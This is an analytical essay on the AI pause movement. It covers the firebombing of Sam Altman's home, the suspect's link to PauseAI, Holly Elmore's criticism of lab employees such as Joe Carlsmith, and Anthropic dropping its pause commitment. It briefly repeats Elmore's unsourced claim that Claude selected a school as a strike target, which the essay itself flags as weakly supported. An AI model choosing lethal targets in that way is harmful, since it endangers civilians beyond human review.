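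Reporters soon found that Moreno-Gama had used PauseAI Global's public server on Discord, a chat platform. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’* reported that he went by "Butlerian Jihadist", a reference to the war against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*. On 3 December 2025 he wrote there, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the violence and described the accused man's time on its Discord server. He joined about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. He had no role in the organisation and attended no events. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as is usual after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realised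 that investigators might need them. Discord also banned him, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

PauseAI's statement described him as a "lone individual", though nobody knew whether he had acted alone. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that in June police were still looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout and might have been helping him. No report connects her to PauseAI.

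Elmore, speaking for PauseAI US, told Goldman that the server belonged to the global organisation, that her group vets its volunteers, and that it has always prohibited violence. Months later she told Shapira that the suspect had posted about pausing AI "once or twice", then added that she didn't remember the number. There were 34 comments, so her first guess understated the connection.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, blamed the rhetoric. She said Elmore never advocates violence but keeps raising the stakes, and that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise young, anxious followers looking for a purpose. She also pointed to an earlier incident in November 2025, when OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers reported that Kirchner, the Stop AI co-founder, was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. He had allegedly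 assaulted one of Stop AI's leaders after suggesting that the group abandon nonviolence. Stop AI says it removed him that year, and he was still missing in April.

In the interview with Shapira, Elmore replied that Weiss-Blatt was doing what she accused PauseAI of doing. If saying that AI is dangerous incites violence, then telling people that Elmore is to blame for a firebombing could incite it too. Elmore had already received some frightening comments. Her argument is a good reply to anyone who wants campaigners to keep quiet, because almost any serious accusation could provoke someone to violence. But it doesn't show that Weiss-Blatt is wrong about the risk, since a movement that tells thousands of people they may all soon die should expect a few of them to react very badly.

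PauseAI Global and Stop AI both argue that organised protest makes violence less likely. They say frightened people will look for something to do, and a peaceful group can occupy them and urge restraint. Moreno-Gama is a discouraging example, since he spent two years on a server that offered many peaceful things to do. When he asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, he was told firmly that it would, and he stopped posting there. But nobody hears about the people such groups have calmed down, so his case can't settle the question. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that ignoring such fears can feed resentment, and that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of these groups.

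Moreno-Gama is known to have feared AI and spent time in these forums. That doesn't show that PauseAI's message led him to do anything, and his mental state makes its influence harder to judge. Even if the message did play some part, campaigners who believe the danger is real would have to weigh that against the risk of not warning anyone.

### The people who agreed and stayed home

Elmore finds it harder to forgive people who share her fear and still won't campaign. She remembers asking, years ago, why the AI safety community didn't tell the public. The answer was that the subject sounded too weird. People would dismiss it and the community would look bad, so it was better for the community to fix the problem itself.

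The launch of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025 convinced Elmore that this attitude had survived. LessWrong was the obvious place to celebrate a book by its founder, but she and Shapira thought the response there was muted. Elmore felt that readers were more excited about the book's critiques, written in their technical language, than about the book itself. She concluded that they had come for an interesting subject and cared less about saving the world, and she called this the betrayal that made her leave.

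Shapira tried to fill the gap with a LessWrong post titled "Statement of Support". In the Doom Debates episode notes, he complained about a lack of mutual knowledge. A thousand people may each privately think a book is right, but none of them knows how many others would support them until they say so in front of one another. He accused the site's leaders of deliberately preventing this mutual knowledge and of treating any attempt to add up support as "political fighting".

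According to Shapira's later account, the LessWrong team replied that the book was great and that there was plenty of interest in it on the site. But they said LessWrong exists to bring out new information, and everybody there already knew what Yudkowsky thought. They wanted the site to stay neutral and told Shapira he was thinking of some other community, and he answered that no such community exists.

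The LessWrong team has the stronger argument, at least about the website. If readers vote for posts to show whose side they are on, the votes no longer help anyone find good arguments. Public support also doesn't always lead to action. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but all three kept building AI. Shapira had also feared that nobody else would rally behind Yudkowsky, but nine months later he was pleased to report that members of Congress, above all Senator Bernie Sanders, had taken up the cause. The book had reached them without much help from LessWrong.

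### Who pays for a pause campaign

Elmore also blames the community's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which mostly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. She knew how to approach it because it had been the main client of her former employer, Rethink Priorities. She told Shapira that she began in the usual way, by suggesting a pause as a possible new cause area. She says the staff were cagey and gave her reasons that made no sense, which she later realised were untrue. This puzzled her because the organisation would pay for a quick look at all sorts of bizarre causes.

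Elmore attributes the refusal to the funder's close ties with Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, does now work there, but that doesn't prove a motive. Elmore didn't tell Shapira what reasons she heard, so nobody can judge from her account whether they were as bad as she says. A funder might turn down a pause campaign because it doubts that protest works or thinks a failed campaign would make later regulation harder.

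Campaigners have had little money. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argues that grassroots advocacy may be the most underfunded part of AI safety, given how urgent it is. Gates also says that underfunded organisations get used to thinking small and pass up chances to act. Gates used to run a grassroots group and is arguing as an insider, but PauseAI Global's total spending of $600,000 since 2023 is consistent with the claim that such groups are short of money.

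### Katja Grace's reply

Some people within AI safety now argue Elmore's side. In November 2026, Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, described a "sophisticated and worldly" position whose holders worry a great deal about over-regulation (Grace, 2026, *Live disagreements with people around me*). She disagrees with them because she thinks too much regulation would do far less harm than too little. She adds that badly designed rules would often just slow development by accident, which is no disaster if you wanted it slower anyway.

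She is equally impatient with the fear that a pause might never end. She compares it to someone on fire who doesn't want you to put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She also rejects the idea that the public is "a kind of wild and crazy god" that experts would be unwise to wake.

This post scored 398 on LessWrong, which suggests that readers there are less hostile to public campaigning than Elmore thinks, though they also vote for posts they merely find interesting.

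Grace deals well with the fear of too much regulation, but the fear of polarisation is harder to answer. PauseAI US wants a treaty, which would need a two-thirds majority in the US Senate and so, in practice, votes from both parties. Yet Sanders is the pause's best-known champion in the Senate, and climate activists and union leaders have organised some of the largest recent protests. If Republicans come to see a pause as a left-wing cause, more protests of that kind could make a treaty less likely even while the polls look good. This is another argument for Elmore's constituent meetings, if she holds enough of them in Republican districts.

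Two weeks later Grace proposed a group of her own, called Firebell. People would join by endorsing a short statement that AI is a dire threat and an emergency (Grace, 2026, in *Memo*). They would then make noise about it by talking to their families at Thanksgiving, writing to politicians, or ringing bells at eight every evening and outside the labs. She hopes a single simple statement will keep the message from drifting. Firebell would also give Shapira the public show of support he had wanted from LessWrong.

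## Is it wrong to work on safety at a frontier lab, and does public shaming help?

Joe Carlsmith, the researcher Elmore called a sellout, is a philosopher who spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, much of it writing about how AI might take power from people. In November 2025 he moved to Anthropic to help write the constitution, or model spec, that sets out how its model Claude should think and behave. He explained the decision in an essay, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*.

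Much of Carlsmith's essay could have come from Elmore. He sees a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future. He thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and that no lab has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He writes that in a wiser and better coordinated world, nobody would let any of these companies build it with what they know today.

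He joined anyway because he thought that Anthropic probably did more good than harm, that his background suited the work, and that he would learn how a lab operates after years of writing about labs from a distance. He admitted that improving the spec, which is his job, may not help much because most of the danger comes from AIs that disobey it. He wasn't sure he was right, and said he would leave if he came to think the move was a mistake.

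Elmore told Shapira that Carlsmith had given every reason not to take the job and then taken it, as if listing the objections had dealt with them. She couldn't stand to see readers congratulate him for it. Her criticism is a little unfair, because Carlsmith does answer the objections. For instance, he replies to people who say the labs need restraining from outside that a pause only buys time for safety research, which somebody still has to do, and that insiders can push for restraint too. But some of his answers are thin. He says he is "mostly just biting the bullet" on the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who worry about AI.

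"Sellout" also implies a financial motive. When readers of Carlsmith's essay on LessWrong asked why he would accept shares in a company whose model he was helping to shape, he agreed that this was a real conflict of interest. He planned to take the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own security, his family and the freedom to fund his own projects. Money therefore mattered to him, but that doesn't show he took the job for it.

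### The counterfactual argument

Carlsmith's essay is a careful version of the counterfactual argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The lab will build dangerous models whether or not I join.
2. If I turn the job down, the work will go to somebody who does it less well.
3. My work will reduce the danger by more than my presence adds to it.
4. So I should join.

In *Holly's basilisk*, a short 2026 essay, Elmore calls this the "Anthropic Defense" and sums it up as "the counterfactual made me do it". She complains that people can make up whatever counterfactual suits them. This is a real problem because nobody can observe the world in which Carlsmith stayed away, but it applies to her own career as well.

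Step 1 is almost certainly true for a single recruit, but much less clearly true for everyone in Carlsmith's position as a group. If all the safety-minded people at Anthropic had refused to work there, it would be a very different company, or might not exist. Carlsmith says he feels worse when he imagines today's AI industry without Anthropic. He adds in a footnote that one also has to imagine what its staff would be doing instead, which is the hard part.

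People most easily fool themselves at step 2, by counting themselves as replaceable when adding up the harm of joining but irreplaceable when adding up the good. Suppose, with invented figures, that Carlsmith's work on the spec would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.10 percentage points and the next candidate's would cut it by 0.08. Then his joining is worth 0.02 points, minus whatever good he would have done elsewhere. A recruit who is easy to replace does little harm by joining, but also little good.

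Carlsmith doesn't cheat in this way, since he says openly that he has unusual skills for the job. But he declines to explain how he compared it with other work he could do, and whether the job is justified depends on that comparison. One reader suggested he could achieve more as a lobbyist or diplomat working for an AI treaty, and the essay doesn't include enough information to tell whether that reader is wrong.

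### Do insiders make the labs safer?

The best evidence for step 3 would be a lab that agreed to stop because its own safety staff asked it to. Anthropic seemed to offer this for a while. Its responsible scaling policy (RSP), a published set of commitments, required stronger precautions as models became more dangerous. Under the original text, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

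Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, helped draft that policy. He defended the approach in a 2023 post, *RSPs are pauses done right*. Elmore says he also told her that the way to get a pause was through conditional commitments, under which a lab stops if certain things happen.

Elmore says Anthropic has since dropped its commitments twice. The published versions support her claim about the second time, but only loosely support the first. The promise to pause dates from version 1.0 (September 2023) and remained through version 2.2 (May 2025), according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic did loosen some details in that period. Carlsmith mentions complaints that it narrowed its security rules against model theft so that they no longer covered employees with access to the model.

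Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause. In place of that promise, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and regular risk reports with some outside review. Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation for the change, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own ai safety pauses*. By the end of May, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times.

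Holden Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made the original promises, argued for the change. He thinks specific commitments were a mistake and would rather set goals. Speaking only for himself, he had earlier said that in an unclear case he would decide whether to pause by asking what a pause would achieve, since rivals might laugh and carry on. That is a reasonable way to decide, but it gives outsiders no commitment to hold the company to. In a LessWrong thread about *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled that Anthropic employees had never described the promise as depending on what other companies did.

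This weakens Hubinger's argument. Competition was always the main reason a lab might break a promise to pause, so a promise that doesn't hold up under competition is worth very little. The people who wrote the policy may still have done some good, because it also influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union. Laws are harder to revise than a company document, and Elmore has wanted them all along.

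Elmore herself gives some evidence that insiders matter. She told Shapira that some of Anthropic's public moves look to her like attempts to keep its employees happy. If she's right, worried employees have influence over the company that they would lose by leaving. The researcher Zoë Hitzig had a different experience at OpenAI, which she left in February 2026 over its advertising plans. Global News reported that she had once believed she could help the company get ahead of the problems AI would cause, but concluded that it had stopped asking the questions she joined to answer.

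### Legitimacy, and the right to object

A respected critic who joins a lab also makes the lab look better. Elmore thinks Carlsmith's arrival reassured Anthropic's staff that they had made the right choice. She offers no evidence for this, but it's plausible, and Carlsmith concedes that people will read his move as an endorsement. He wrote the essay partly to correct that impression, but far more people will hear that he joined than will read several thousand words about his reservations.

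Shapira suggested that people like Carlsmith set conditions. If Anthropic wanted to hire him, he said, it would at least have to let him put on his profile, "I work at Anthropic, but somebody should stop us." He would also want the company to say something similar. He compared this to forming a union, because one recruit has little bargaining power but a company that needs many recruits might give in.

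Carlsmith had got about half of the terms that Shapira supposed nobody had ever negotiated. He needs approval to publish about his work at Anthropic, but he can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He has kept giving interviews, such as Forethought's *Consciousness and competition*. He hadn't signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, though some other Anthropic employees had. He told readers he was unsure about its demand for strong public support and might still sign.

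Elmore also said that Anthropic makes people sign the kind of non-disparagement and secrecy agreements that got OpenAI into trouble. That used to be partly true. In 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in *Habryka’s Shortform Feed* that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to promise never to criticise it and never to reveal the promise. One former employee confirmed signing such an agreement in 2022, while another who left in 2023 had never been offered one.

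An Anthropic co-founder replied that the company had put non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements and in some contracts outside the US. He said it was now removing them and would not enforce the old ones against anyone raising safety concerns. Anthropic had also never threatened to take away shares people had already earned, which was the worst part of the OpenAI affair. So Elmore's charge, which she made in the present tense in 2026, was about two years out of date.

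Soon after her interview with Shapira, insiders did speak up together. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This is close to what Shapira had in mind. But The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Dario Amodei signed it too, so signing didn't take much courage for Anthropic's employees. The letter also asked for the means to slow down, which is less than a pause.

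On 8 September 2026, 27-year-old Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic because it and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". He called on other staff to rethink their work, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before any of his shares would have vested and that his announcement had more than 115 million views by the next day. OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), an AI-generated summary, says that Anthropic's alignment lead echoed his concerns and admitted that the company has no clear solution for aligning superintelligence.

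Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Coxon wasn't saying anything new. Amodei called for a slower pace four days later, but he had been moving that way since June, so Coxon can't take much of the credit.

Coxon's exit is good evidence that someone who resigns can get more attention than someone who stays and objects. It is weaker evidence about people like Carlsmith, because Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. He was making the models more capable and had no safety work to abandon. The public also listened to him because he had worked at both companies, so a defender of joining could say that people have to join a lab before they can resign from it. But someone who plans to do this may find it harder to leave once their shares have vested.

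### Naming people and guessing at their motives

Elmore could have made nearly all of these arguments without attacking anyone, but she names people because she thinks politeness has failed. She told Shapira that if she asks lab employees whether they have considered the ethics of their jobs, they say yes and recite a polished account of why they had to join. She would rather say something that stings, in the hope that a good person will care more about the danger than about the insult. She also said that "the benefit of the doubt is what the AI industry depends on," so she tells the audience what she believes someone's real motives are.

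Shapira agrees that it is fair and useful to tell someone that joining a lab is morally bad, but he objects to announcing what their motives are. Two people can behave in the same way for opposite reasons, and people often don't understand their own motives. He expected that if Elmore guessed the motives of ten people, she would be right about at least one or two and wrong about some of the others. Those who resent the guess then ignore the moral point that came with it.

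Shapira has the stronger argument here. Elmore's case against Carlsmith rests on what he wrote and did, and it would be just as strong if his motives were pure. She has a point that audiences need to know whom to trust, but they can judge that from facts about salaries, shares and friendships, which people can check.

Elmore's treatment of Dean Ball, a policy writer who joined OpenAI, shows how her method goes wrong. In April 2026 she posted a clip of him and wrote that he supported a "usurpation of power" from the US government by AI companies. Ball did use the word, but he was choosing between that and the US government "sort of taking over the world", and he said he would "ultimately" side with the West Coast. Elmore's comment left out that alternative, although anyone who played the clip would hear it. Shapira thought Ball might only have meant that private companies do some things better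 than the state, which is probably too generous. Elmore later claimed that Ball had really wanted to work at Anthropic, but admitted to Shapira that she had no proof at hand. She also said that Ball had posted a reply to one of her earlier attacks and deleted it before she could read it.

Elmore's dispute with Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long newsletter on AI and puts his P(doom) at about 70 percent, began with a better argument. She thinks that someone who warns that AI will kill everyone while sounding excited about each new model teaches readers that they needn't act on the warning. She also says she asked him when he would write about Anthropic dropping its RSP, and he said he would once the company had "a minute to breathe". Shapira then asked whether she really thought the newsletter was consistently positive about Anthropic and never criticised it, and she said yes.

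In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous, and he set out to examine how far it had broken its promises. Shapira remembers Mowshowitz telling Elmore on Twitter that he was getting more criticism than his role deserved. Elmore says it was three tweets.

According to Elmore, whose account is the only one available, Yudkowsky objected to her calling out lab employees and several times compared it to executing prisoners of war. She answered that the employees aren't anyone's prisoners and are still building AI. He also told her he feared what she would do with power in his movement. The conversation more or less ended their relationship.

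### Holly's basilisk

Elmore's essay takes its title from Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future superintelligence that tortures people who failed to help create it. In her version, the threat comes from humans. She imagines an AI disaster that kills many people but leaves the rest able to respond, after which governments impose a pause. She predicts that the survivors will want justice, and that AI developers who say they broke no law will fare no better than the Nazi defendants who said the same at Nuremberg. She suggests calling the developers' trials "the Berkeley trials".

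One piece of Elmore's evidence is weaker than she makes it sound. She writes that Anthropic was involved in the killing of 156 people, 120 of them children, in the Iran war on 28 February 2026. She told Shapira that Claude had selected the target, a school, but gave him no source for this. In the same answer she said that a human was supposed to have reviewed the target and ruled it out, and that we may never know exactly what happened.

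When Shapira asked whether she really wanted to imprison people who work at the labs now, Elmore said it would be just to imprison those who knowingly put others at risk. She ruled out vigilante justice, did not advocate executions, and thought a government might sensibly waive prison in exchange for cooperation. Mostly she wanted employees to think about the prospect of prison while they could still quit.

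Shapira did not support retroactive punishment. He said that if lawmakers come to see the danger, they can ban the work and punish anyone who continues, and if they never see it, everyone is in trouble anyway. The US Constitution also forbids punishing people for acts that were legal when they committed them, so Elmore would need an international court, which is what she has in mind.

Her threat could also backfire, because an engineer who expects to go to prison after a pause has a strong reason to oppose one. She could fix this by promising amnesty to anyone who leaves now. One of her readers went further and said that if a pause came soon enough, the company leaders could go unpunished for everything they had done to bring about the race.

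### Does condemnation change minds?

Little research deals directly with people in Carlsmith's position, but some comes close. Perez-Truglia and Troiano (2018), in *Shaming Tax Delinquents*, wrote to more than 34,000 people in three American states who owed tax, and varied how visible the debt would be to their neighbours. Greater visibility made people who owed less than $2,500 more likely to pay, but had no significant effect on people who owed more. If the same pattern holds at AI labs, shame will work better on people with less money at stake, such as those still deciding whether to apply, than on employees whose shares are worth a fortune.

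Kalla and Broockman (2020) tested a gentler approach in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation*. In one of their experiments, canvassers who only gave voters arguments about immigration had no effect. Canvassers who also listened without judging and exchanged personal stories made voters' attitudes less hostile for at least four months. The effect was small, and the voters' incomes didn't depend on their opinions, as lab employees' incomes may. But the result is some evidence against Elmore's assumption that being gentle doesn't work.

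Elmore didn't give Shapira an example of anyone who had quit a lab because she shamed them. Evidence that she has influenced bystanders is easier to find. After she published *“Influence from within” on AI doesn’t work, so bye bye*, a reader who disagreed with her overall wrote that she "might basically be right" and that they might come to agree with her. Shapira says he got into this way of thinking partly through her.
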